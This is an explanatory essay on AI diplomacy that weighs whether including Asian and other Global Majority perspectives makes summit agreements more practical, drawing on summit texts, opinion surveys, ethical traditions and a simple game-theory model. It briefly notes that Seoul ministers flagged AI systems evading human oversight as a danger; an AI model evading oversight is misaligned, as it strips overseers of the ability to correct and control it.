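# Cultural and regional perspectives in AI diplomacy, and whether including them changes what is agreed

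## How countries negotiate about AI, and the claim to be tested

AI diplomacy is the effort by governments to agree on how to develop, use and control artificial intelligence. They negotiate at a series of international summits, at the United Nations and in smaller groups of states, and the companies that build the technology often attend. Most of this diplomacy is recent. The first global summit on AI safety was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England.

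People who follow these talks often say that they go better when more regions and cultures take part, especially Asian ones. One argument for this is fairness. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that more than 80 percent of the world's people live in the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The other argument is that negotiators who know more of the world's languages, laws and institutions should write agreements that work in more places. Only the second argument depends on what the talks produce, and specialists have mixed views on it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, urge organisers to include perspectives from the Global South, but also list "watered-down outcomes" as a risk of opening the summits to every country.

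### Where governments meet

Some of the talks happen in clubs, whose members decide whom to admit. The G7 consists of seven large, rich democracies, and Japan is the only Asian member. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 members, most of them wealthy, and neither China nor India belongs to it. Both clubs acted early on AI. The OECD adopted a set of AI principles in 2019, and in 2023 the G7, then chaired by Japan, drew up a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. A small, like-minded group can agree on a text quickly, though Velasco and colleagues note that it sacrifices perceived legitimacy to do so.

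In the AI summit series, the host government draws up both the guest list and the agenda. These are the meetings so far, and the next one:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park: 28 countries and the European Union signed the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- May 2024, Seoul: leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one text and ministers of 27 countries and the EU another, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
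- February 2025, Paris: the first list of signatories, from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States or the United Kingdom.
- February 2026, New Delhi: 87 countries, the United States and China among them, appear with the EU and a UN fund in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).
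- June 2027, Geneva: the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The host government therefore decides whom to include at each summit. The UK invited 28 participants to the ministers' day at Bletchley Park, while France drew participants from over 100 countries. Hosts are also chosen informally. During the New Delhi summit, Switzerland's president offered Geneva as the next venue, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, a plan that Hickok and colleagues described as unconfirmed a month later.

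Every member state has a seat at the United Nations. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is a resolution that sets the terms for the Global Dialogue, an annual forum of up to two days on AI governance, and for a scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions. The resolution covers only non-military AI. Member states negotiated successive drafts from January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote that August. For each Dialogue, the Assembly's president appoints one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's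 *UN AI Governance*. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs of the second, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings", the closest the forum comes to a negotiated text.

Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still hold the deciding role at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out what they agreed. Companies, scientists and campaigners also attend both the summits and UN meetings.

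Some of the talks are unofficial, and diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who represent their governments. Track 2, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, refers to talks between private people such as scientists or religious leaders. In Track 1.5 talks, private experts meet with officials, who often attend in a private capacity. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes non-government organisations as the hosts that provide neutral ground.

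The unofficial tracks give up authority in return for candour. Nobody at a Track 2 meeting can commit a government, but a participant can float an idea without a foreign ministry having to own it. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, counts among the uses of such meetings that they keep a channel open when officials are not speaking to each other. Its handbook, *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, gives the aim as new thinking "that can inform the formal process". In AI an example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of discussions between scientists from the United States and China, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) presents as a complement to official initiatives. (Velasco and colleagues also write of a "Track 1" and a "Track 2", but they mean an inner and an outer circle of summit guests.)

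### What they sign

The texts these negotiations produce differ in who makes the promise and how firmly it binds them. A treaty is legally binding. Under the criteria in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states or international organisations must conclude it in writing, international law must govern it, and the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties. Governments usually call a text a "declaration" to signal that they are taking on no legal duty, but some declarations have been treaties, including the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong.

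The AI summit declarations are non-binding, as their wording shows. At Bletchley Park, the signatories resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most capable systems, and each may judge what is appropriate. In the New Delhi declaration, the signatories "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, described as "a voluntary and non-binding framework".

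The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signatories must ratify the convention to be bound by it, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states.

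In a company pledge, firms make commitments at an event that governments host. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each framework would describe how the company assesses severe risks and at what threshold it would judge a risk intolerable. Other companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

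Technical standards are detailed instructions, written by committees of specialists, for jobs such as testing a system or recording its failures. A standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can require people to follow it. These categories overlap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' frameworks with existing standards to recommend what future standards should contain, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference. A voluntary pledge can therefore come closer to having practical force than a treaty that is still awaiting ratifications.

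### Four premises

The claim that wider inclusion leads to more practical agreements joins four premises:

1. Regions hold views on AI that the usual negotiators lack.
2. Inviting those regions brings their views into the talks.
3. The views change the text.
4. The changed text is more practical.

Each premise can be true while the next is false, and the whole claim holds only if all four are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole claim about a 41 percent chance.

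People in a region may share a distinct view that their delegates never voice. Delegates speak for governments, and a government may care more about chips and investment than about ideas common in its society. A cultural perspective is a position based on values or ideas shared in a society, whereas a regional position is anything the governments or organisations of a region ask for, whatever their motive. Inviting a government therefore brings in its position, but not necessarily the cultural perspective of its society.

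Countries invited to a summit may also be left out of some of its meetings. China, India, Indonesia and Kenya all took part in the first day at Bletchley Park. On the second day, a smaller group met the AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as the EU and ten countries, of which only Japan, South Korea and Singapore were Asian. The other 18 countries that had signed the declaration are not listed. Yet *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) recalls that the final closed session, which Cuéllar attended, discussed how to build human values into AI when cultures disagree sharply about their ideals. Cuéllar also credits all 28 governments with a joint commitment to test advanced models before release. The declaration they signed contains no such commitment, so Cuéllar may have attributed an outcome of the smaller meeting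 to every country at the summit.

Views can also be heard without changing the text. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Governments also settle much of the wording before the summit. The EU's member states finished voting to endorse the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, in a document from the Council of the European Union (2026), already has the concluding paragraphs in their final form, with the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. A delegation that first raises its point at the summit is probably too late to change the text. Being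 present, being heard and influencing the text are different degrees of inclusion, and a guest list is evidence only of the first.

Finally, a text can change without becoming more useful. Suppose a delegation gets a sentence added on the need for AI to respect cultural diversity. The delegation has influenced the text, but the new sentence doesn't require anyone to do anything.

Those who think inclusion dilutes agreements usually accept that newcomers change the text. But they argue, against the advocates of inclusion, that a text more governments must accept has to require less of each. In their terms, an agreement gains breadth (the number of states or the share of the relevant activity it covers) and loses depth (the extent to which it makes its parties do something they would not have done anyway). It is also possible to favour including more Asian countries without favouring the inclusion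 of every country. Velasco and colleagues sketch a core group of 16 to negotiate about the most advanced AI, with six Asian members (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates) and none from Africa or Latin America.

### Five tests of a practical agreement

A practical agreement specifies who does what by when, provides a way to check, and is then carried out. That gives five yes-or-no questions. Here is an invented clause as an example: "Each signatory government will test one widely used chatbot in its main national language for dangerous medical advice by 31 December 2028, and will share the results as appropriate."

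| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named actor? | Yes | Each signatory government |
| Is there a specific act? | Yes | A test of one chatbot, in one language, for one fault |
| Is there a deadline? | Yes | 31 December 2028 |
| Is there a means of checking? | No | "As appropriate" lets a government share nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the test |
| Is there evidence that it was done? | No | No government has reported a result |

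The clause scores three out of five. It would score four if the negotiators replaced "share the results as appropriate" with "publish the results", and it could earn the last point only after governments had acted. Real texts can score four. The Seoul company pledge named the firms, specified a document to publish and set a date, and anyone can check whether a document is public. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria each. This is evidence that those frameworks were published, but not that every company kept its pledge, or kept it on time.

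These tests miss two things. The first is depth, or whether an agreement leads a government to do anything it wouldn't have done otherwise. A government that had already planned to test the chatbot could pass all five tests without changing anything. The second is what a meeting achieves beyond its written agreement. Cuéllar thought the relationships and trust that formed around the Bletchley summit were arguably as consequential as the commitments, which may well be right. But defending inclusion on those grounds is different from claiming that it makes agreements more practical, and would need different evidence.

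### The missing comparison

The claim that including more perspectives changes what is agreed is causal. It compares the agreement a broad group reached with the one a narrower group would have reached at an otherwise identical summit. Because only the actual summit can be studied, even one with many participants and a text that passed every test would not settle the main question.

Comparing the summits does not show whether including more countries changes what is agreed, because too much else changed between them. From Bletchley Park to New Delhi, the number of signatory countries grew from 28 to 87, and the emphasis moved from the dangers of the most capable systems towards access to AI. But the host had also changed, from the United Kingdom to India, and each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, as Velasco and colleagues observed even before the Paris summit.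 The technology had also advanced, and the United States had changed presidents. India might have produced much the same declaration in New Delhi with Bletchley's guest list.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. Governments readily sign texts that require little of them, so a vague declaration can attract many signatories. Anyone who then compared declarations would find that those with many signatories are vague, and might wrongly conclude that the number of signatories made them so.

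One partial substitute for the comparison nobody can make is to compare two groups at the same summit. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted their texts on one day, and the ministers of 27 countries and the EU adopted a statement the next. The ministers' statement is more specific on some points, which suggests that more signatories do not always mean a weaker text. The ministers named particular dangers, such as AI systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight, and they aimed to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The leaders' texts contain neither. This is thin evidence, because leaders tend to sign general statements and leave the detail to ministers, all ten of the leaders' countries were also in the larger group, and China, which had signed at Bletchley Park, is on neither list.

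The other substitute is to follow a phrase through successive drafts of one agreement. The third revision of the UN resolution on the Global Dialogue, for instance, added the explicit limit to non-military AI. Readers can use the drafts to date a change to within weeks, but they can't tell which government asked for the change or what it gave in return unless the negotiators' proposals are also public.

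## How views on AI differ between regions, and how much of the difference is cultural

Inviting more regions to the talks can add new views only if those regions hold them. People usually look for such views in opinion polls, a region's moral philosophy, or what its governments ask for, and these three often don't match. For example, Brazilians worry about AI almost as much as Americans do, but no one can infer from that what either government will ask for at a summit.

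### What people think of AI

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed about 33,000 adults in 25 countries. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the median country, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, 34 percent were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. These are the answers from nine of the countries, in percent:

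| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Remainder, mostly no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

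People in the four Asian countries were less worried than Americans, but not very enthusiastic. Swedes were as likely as South Koreans to be mainly excited, and more likely than Indians. India's low level of concern is also partly due to the quarter of respondents who gave no answer. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

Responses are more positive when surveys ask whether AI is good or bad overall. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, asked people in 24 countries in 2024 and 2025 whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 respondents and found that 57 percent of those who gave a verdict called AI good. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, by Rice and Wu, used an older Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, where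 the share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43 to 85 percent. India ranked highest, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such studies. India can therefore rank first or about average for optimism, depending on the survey, so anyone citing a poll as evidence that a region is "pro-AI" should include the question asked.

Age explains some of the variation. In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, against 18 percent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. But Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, and people there are less worried than people in most countries. In the United States, the age gap is only seven points.

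Income is a worse explanation, at least for the extremes, since the United States and South Korea are both rich. But income does predict awareness of AI. Across the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI.

Within countries, people who have heard more about AI tend to be more excited about it, but this pattern holds less well between countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. Americans are less than half as likely as South Koreans to be mainly excited, even though more than twice as many of them had heard a lot about AI (47 percent against 21).

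*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a statistical study of 47 countries, tried to separate several of these explanations. It started from the finding that people in emerging economies accept AI more readily than people in rich ones. The gap shrank by 35 to 40 percent when the study accounted for how democratic each country was, and became small or statistically insignificant when it also accounted for age, education, income and knowledge of AI. People in less democratic countries were still somewhat more accepting of AI. Adding an index of how individualist or collectivist each society is, the difference people most often cite between East and West, changed the results little.

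This is decent evidence against a simple cultural explanation, though it can't rule culture out. The fullest version of the comparison uses about a dozen explanatory variables, which is a lot for only 47 countries. The democracy index also counts "political culture" among its five components, so controlling for democracy partly controls for culture too. The link with democracy could also be interpreted in other ways. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, found a similar gap between Western and other countries in a 31-country survey from 2023, and suggests that people may prefer an algorithm where officials are corrupt or inconsistent, which would be a judgment about institutions. Howell also suggests two explanations that would be cultural: people outside the West may see machines differently or differ in their psychology.

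Some of the gap may also come from how pollsters find people. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) collected the 47-country data from online panels, and their *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies have more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that they had heard less about AI than people in rich countries. Both findings can be right if an online panel in Nigeria mostly reaches educated people who are often online. Those people would probably also be keener on AI than their neighbours.

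#### Values and verdicts

Flanders and Nungsari tested values more directly. They sorted their respondents into eleven groups by social position and by their values on matters such as religion, family and authority, but not by their views on AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49 percent in a group of religious traditionalists to 62 percent in a group of secular individualists, but three other religious groups were also above 60 percent. The groups accounted for 0.7 percent of the variation in people's answers. That figure slightly understates how much values matter, because yes-or-no answers always vary a lot between individuals. Even two groups of equal size with 40 and 60 percent in favour would account for only 4 percent. Still, every group was deeply divided about AI, and the best predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology.

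They also grouped countries by their values, and the groups cut across Asia. Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand fell in with Sweden, Canada and the United States. Malaysia and Pakistan joined Kenya, Peru and others, while Bangladesh and Indonesia joined Egypt and Morocco. (Neither China nor India was in the data.)

The last of these groups gives the best evidence that culture matters. Of the people there who gave a verdict, 66 percent called AI good, the highest share of the three groups, but their answers weren't clearly related to their optimism about science. In the group with Japan and the United States, a typical increase in that optimism raised the chance of a favourable answer by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers trained a model on 23 countries and used it to predict answers in the remaining one, it did little better than chance for Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia or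 Morocco. People there seem to like AI for different reasons than people elsewhere, so culture may affect why people approve of AI more than whether they do.

Opinion on AI also changes faster than culture probably does. In a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were mainly concerned about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries surveyed by the polling firm Ipsos.

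Trust in government may be one of the more useful survey findings for diplomacy. In the 2025 Pew survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. That trust probably gives an Indian negotiator more freedom than an American or Greek one to decide what their country wants.

### What four ethical traditions imply

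Polls record attitudes, but traditions of moral thought can supply reasons, and perhaps concerns that other negotiators would miss. People most often cite Ubuntu, Confucianism, Buddhism and Indian philosophy, none of which is a single doctrine.

Ubuntu is a family of ideas from southern Africa, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984) that people achieve personhood by taking on obligations in a community, and that they can fail to achieve it. Thaddeus Metz turned such ideas into a rule of conduct in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007). Roughly, an act is right if it helps people share a way of life and care for one another, and wrong if it divides them or fosters ill will. Metz later applied this to machines in *African Reasons Why Artificial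 Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), arguing that a system that simply adds up benefits would neglect human dignity, the rights of groups and the special claims of family. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argues more broadly in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) that people who define a person by the ability to reason, as much European philosophy does, will tend to judge machines by reasoning too and overlook how machines affect relationships.

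Ubuntu does not have to put the group first. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that Menkiti left too little room for individual rights. He defended a more moderate view, in which people belong to communities but can also criticise and leave them.

Confucian ethics also starts from relationships, but gives them more structure. In *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), Roger Ames describes people as made up of their roles, such as child, parent, teacher or official, each with its own duties. A person becomes good by performing these roles well. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2017), JeeLoo Liu draws rules for machines from this. A robot should first fulfil its assigned role, then avoid doing to people what they would most dislike, and then help them to improve morally. It should also refuse to help with projects that would make them morally worse. The duty to help people improve goes further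 than most codes of AI ethics, which require designers to prevent harm but rarely require a product to improve its user's character, and a liberal critic would ask who decides what counts as improvement.

Buddhist philosophers deny that there is a permanent self. They hold that what people call a self is a changing bundle of processes that depend on other things, and that much suffering comes from clinging to it. On this view, the line between a human and a machine is less fundamental than it looks, though that does not make today's machines conscious. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues that an AI system should be called excellent only if it is both technically and ethically good, and that being ethically good means helping to relieve suffering. Peter Hershock's main worry in *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) is that systems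 that learn what people crave and then supply it can weaken people's ability to choose what to attend to, even if every user has consented and no data has leaked.

Indian philosophy includes some Buddhist thought and much that contradicts it. Its schools disagree sharply about machines. The Samkhya school treats intellect as part of the material world and consciousness as separate from it, so a machine could be intelligent without being aware of anything. The Carvaka materialists held that consciousness arises from matter, much as fermentation gives ordinary ingredients the power to intoxicate, which leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. The concept of dharma includes duties common to everyone, such as truthfulness, and others that depend on a person's station in life. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen uses the distinction between *niti*, correct rules and institutions,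 and *nyaya*, justice as people actually experience it. If a welfare algorithm caused people to go hungry, a government could not defend it under *nyaya* by showing that it followed the proper procedure.

The example of a companion chatbot for an elderly woman who lives alone helps show whether these ideas would add anything to a negotiation. A negotiator working from existing AI principles would probably ask whether she had agreed to use it, whether it was safe and who could read her conversations. Someone influenced by Ubuntu might ask whether her neighbours had stopped visiting. A Confucian might worry that her children now felt excused from looking after her, and Hershock would want to know whether the company had designed the chatbot to keep her talking. The last three concerns are good ones, and the usual questions don't cover them. But a European could raise them too, and critics of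 social media often have.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, makes a similar point about published AI principles. Themes such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability recur across a database of more than 100 sets of principles from governments and companies in Europe, China, Japan and elsewhere. Younas argues that traditions support these themes for different reasons, and that fairness, for example, may rest on individual rights, Confucian harmony or divine justice. If so, including more cultures may add new reasons for rules that the usual negotiators already accept. The documents may also look alike because their writers copied each other, and Younas notes that many refer to earlier ones.

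Younas also argues that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is largely Western, since many religions tell of powerful beings who come and go without destroying humanity. This is a weak argument about risk. One of the examples is the Dajjal, whom Islamic tradition usually describes as a great deceiver and a terrible trial for believers. More importantly, old stories can explain why an audience finds a danger believable, but they aren't evidence of whether engineers can control an AI system.

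### What governments outside Asia ask for

Governments rarely argue from philosophy in negotiations, and their requests are easier to find in the strategies and declarations they publish. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out a common approach for its members, and the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which governments endorsed in Kigali, proposes a $60 billion fund. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the *Santiago Declaration* in 2023. The EU's main statement is a law, the *AI Act* (2024). The clearest recent US statement is *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House.

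| | Main request | Risks emphasised | Preferred means |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Investment, computing power, skills and data for AI built in Africa | Bias, lost jobs, disinformation, damage to African languages and knowledge | National strategies, regional cooperation, outside finance |
| Latin American governments | A joint regional voice and AI that suits the region | Discrimination, inequality, misuse of personal data | Ethical principles based on those of UNESCO, and a regional council |
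| European Union | Stricter rules for riskier uses | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and large-scale risks from the most capable models | Binding law with fines |
| United States, 2025 | Faster development and exports of American AI | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Chinese influence over standards | Export deals, export controls and less regulation at home |

The similarities in this table don't follow cultural lines. The African Union and the United States both put growth ahead of regulation, and the African Union wants to obtain the AI infrastructure that the United States wants to sell. Latin American governments and the EU both talk about AI in terms of rights, though Latin America has so far relied much more on principles than on enforceable rules.

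The American position also shows that a government's requests can have little to do with its society's culture. The United States signed at Bletchley Park and New Delhi but not at Paris in between. American culture can't have changed much in those 27 months, but the administration and the texts did. Governments in rich countries also use the language of culture. The Action Plan, for example, says that international bodies have promoted "cultural agendas" at odds with American values.

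### A test for calling a position cultural

A country's position on AI is cultural, or at least more than a response to circumstances, if the country would probably keep it even after its economic interests and technical capacity changed. A government that would drop its position after the country gained a few data centres and a successful AI company does not hold it for cultural reasons.

Nobody can run this experiment, but historical comparisons can partly substitute for it. Researchers can compare a country's position before and after its circumstances changed. They can also compare countries that have similar interests but different cultures, or similar cultures but different interests. A country's form of government can also explain its position, so it's best to compare countries with similar governments where possible.

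#### Data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is the idea that a country should control data about its people, sometimes by requiring companies to store it there. It is popular with governments from very different cultures, including the EU, India, China and many African states. In all of these places, foreign companies, most of them American, hold or could hold much of the people's data.

The United States was for years the main defender of free data flows. Then the Chinese-owned app TikTok became popular with Americans. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force its owner to sell it, and President Biden ordered limits on bulk sales of Americans' sensitive data to countries including China. The United States was now in the position that others had been in for years, and it reacted in much the same way even though its values had not become collectivist. This suggests that most demands for data sovereignty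 are about interests and security.

At least one view about the control of data is probably cultural. The Māori data network Te Mana Raraunga describes data about Māori people and their environment as *taonga*, a treasure that carries obligations to ancestors and descendants. Someone who believes this would have no reason to stop if a Māori company owned the servers, because it would still matter who used the data and for what. But the view belongs to a people within a state, and New Zealand's delegates may or may not put it forward.

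#### Privacy

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence against the common claim that the West values privacy and East Asia doesn't. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for breaking data privacy standards, and Chinese AI principles include privacy as a value. Europe and the United States also differ considerably from each other on privacy. In 2021 China adopted a general law on personal information, while the United States still relied on separate laws for subjects such as health and children.

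The difference between Europe and the United States may be more cultural, since both are rich, democratic and technically advanced. James Whitman argued in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004) that Europeans see privacy as a matter of dignity, which a newspaper or company can violate, whereas Americans see it mainly as freedom from the state. Interests also play some part, since the largest companies that make their money from personal data are American, but Whitman traces the contrast to long before those companies existed.

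On privacy, China differs mainly in how far the law restrains the state, which has more to do with its form of government than with Confucianism. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural inheritance, but its courts can rule against the government on privacy. Culture does affect how people justify privacy. Hongladarom, for example, defends it on Buddhist grounds without assuming a permanent self for it to protect, and traces violations of it to greed, hatred and delusion. But such justifications don't explain most of the variation in the rules.

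#### Access before frontier risk

Many governments in the Global Majority ask for access to chips, models and training before they ask for limits on the most advanced systems. In Latin America, the Pew figures don't support explaining this by a more hopeful attitude towards technology. People there are at least as worried about AI as people in the median country, and Brazilians are much more worried.

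Capacity explains the difference better than culture does. A government whose researchers can't get enough chips has an urgent reason to ask for them, and little power over the handful of companies that could build a dangerous system. As countries gain AI companies of their own, they seem to take more part in talks about severe risks. South Korea hosted the second summit, and firms from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates joined the safety pledge made there. This evidence is only suggestive, because the firms also had a commercial interest in looking responsible. Capacity also doesn't explain every case, since the United States had the most capacity in 2025 and still put growth first.

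It would be stronger evidence of cultural influence if a country kept asking for access to computing power on behalf of others after it had enough for itself. Ubuntu would give an African government a reason to do that, but this can't be tested yet because no African government has enough computing power.

A position that fails this test can still be new and useful to the other negotiators. A Kenyan official may know which safety tests are practical in a country with few specialists, and that knowledge comes from circumstances that Kenya would be glad to change. So the first premise, that other regions hold views the usual negotiators lack, can be true even if culture explains very little. The test does affect how to respond, because investment can satisfy a demand for computing power but not someone who believes that nobody should sell the data of the dead.

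### Whether misunderstanding is the main obstacle

If much of the difference between regions is exaggerated or negotiable, perhaps they could cooperate more than they do. A 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, researchers in Cambridge and Beijing, gives the fullest version of this argument. It focuses on East Asia on one side and Europe and North America on the other, and draws on a July 2019 workshop with British, Chinese and Japanese scholars.

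The first part of their argument is that mistrust is one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, and that misunderstanding causes more of it than people suppose. Many in the West, for example, think China's social credit system gives every citizen a single score. The scholars they cite describe a patchwork of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud or corruption. Widely reported American estimates of China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese participants at the workshop said that people in China, for their part, often treat the United States as if it were the whole of the West. Language adds to the misunderstanding on the English-speaking side, because Chinese researchers usually read English but few English-speaking researchers read Chinese.

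The second part of the argument, which draws on Cass Sunstein and John Rawls, is that people can agree on practice without agreeing on principle. Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreement" describes how judges who disagree about the theory of law can still decide a case the same way. Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is a set of rules that people with different worldviews each support for their own reasons. Charles Taylor's example is human rights, which a Western liberal can base on the special standing of the human individual and a Buddhist can reach from a very different starting point. In AI, a Confucian and a liberal could both want a human doctor to check a diagnosis, the Confucian because of the doctor's duties and the liberal because of the patient's rights.

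The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that rules reached in this way risk becoming too "thin", with no moral content left. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a rule with several independent justifications should be sturdier than a rule with one, provided that each group really endorses it. This seems right for specific rules. An agreement to have a doctor check each diagnosis, for example, makes clear exactly what to do, even though it is thin on theory. The answer works less well for a word like "fairness", which governments can agree on because each means something different by it. Such an agreement may lack both a shared theory and a clear instruction.

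#### When interests conflict

The harder objection is that two governments can understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system for safety tests. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a country, with higher numbers better:

| What the two countries do | Case A: mistrust | Case B: conflict of interest |
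|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 each | 3 each |
| One skips the tests | 3 for the one that skips, 1 for the one that tests | 4 for the one that skips, 1 for the one that tests |
| Both skip | 2 each | 2 each |

In case A, each country prefers to test if the other tests and to skip if the other skips. If *p* is the chance that the other country will test, testing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is better when *p* is above one half. If each country wrongly believes the other will probably skip, both will skip, and a workshop that corrects the mistake could lead both to test.

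In case B, being the only one to skip is worth more than testing together. Testing is now worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and skipping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is higher by exactly 1 whatever *p* is. Better understanding doesn't help and may even confirm that the other side is tempted to cheat. A way to detect skipping, combined with a penalty greater than 1, would help. The two cases have the same countries and cultures and differ only in how much a country gains from going first.

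The paper cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states with different ethics can agree. But all nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the 2017 negotiations for that treaty, even though they knew why other countries wanted it. On autonomous weapons, the paper says that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel and France opposed a ban, while China supported a ban on their use but not on their development. This split seems to follow military power more than cultural differences between East and West.

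The paper accepts that deep disagreements will remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual and the state. It also considers the objection that powerful states and companies have little incentive to cooperate, and replies that international networks of experts have changed the behaviour of powerful actors before. Experts helped Washington and Moscow reach a shared understanding of nuclear arms control, and others helped coordinate policies to protect the ozone layer. Both efforts succeeded, but Washington and Moscow already wanted to avoid an accidental war, as in case A, and the ozone treaty changed countries' incentives by also restricting trade with those that stayed out.

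The paper makes a good case that misunderstandings are common and worth correcting. Its case that they matter more than people usually suppose is weaker, because it never measures them against conflicts of interest. The importance of misunderstandings probably varies by subject. Countries that want to stop criminals from using AI to make a pathogen are close to case A, but they may well be in case B when they compete to build the most capable model.

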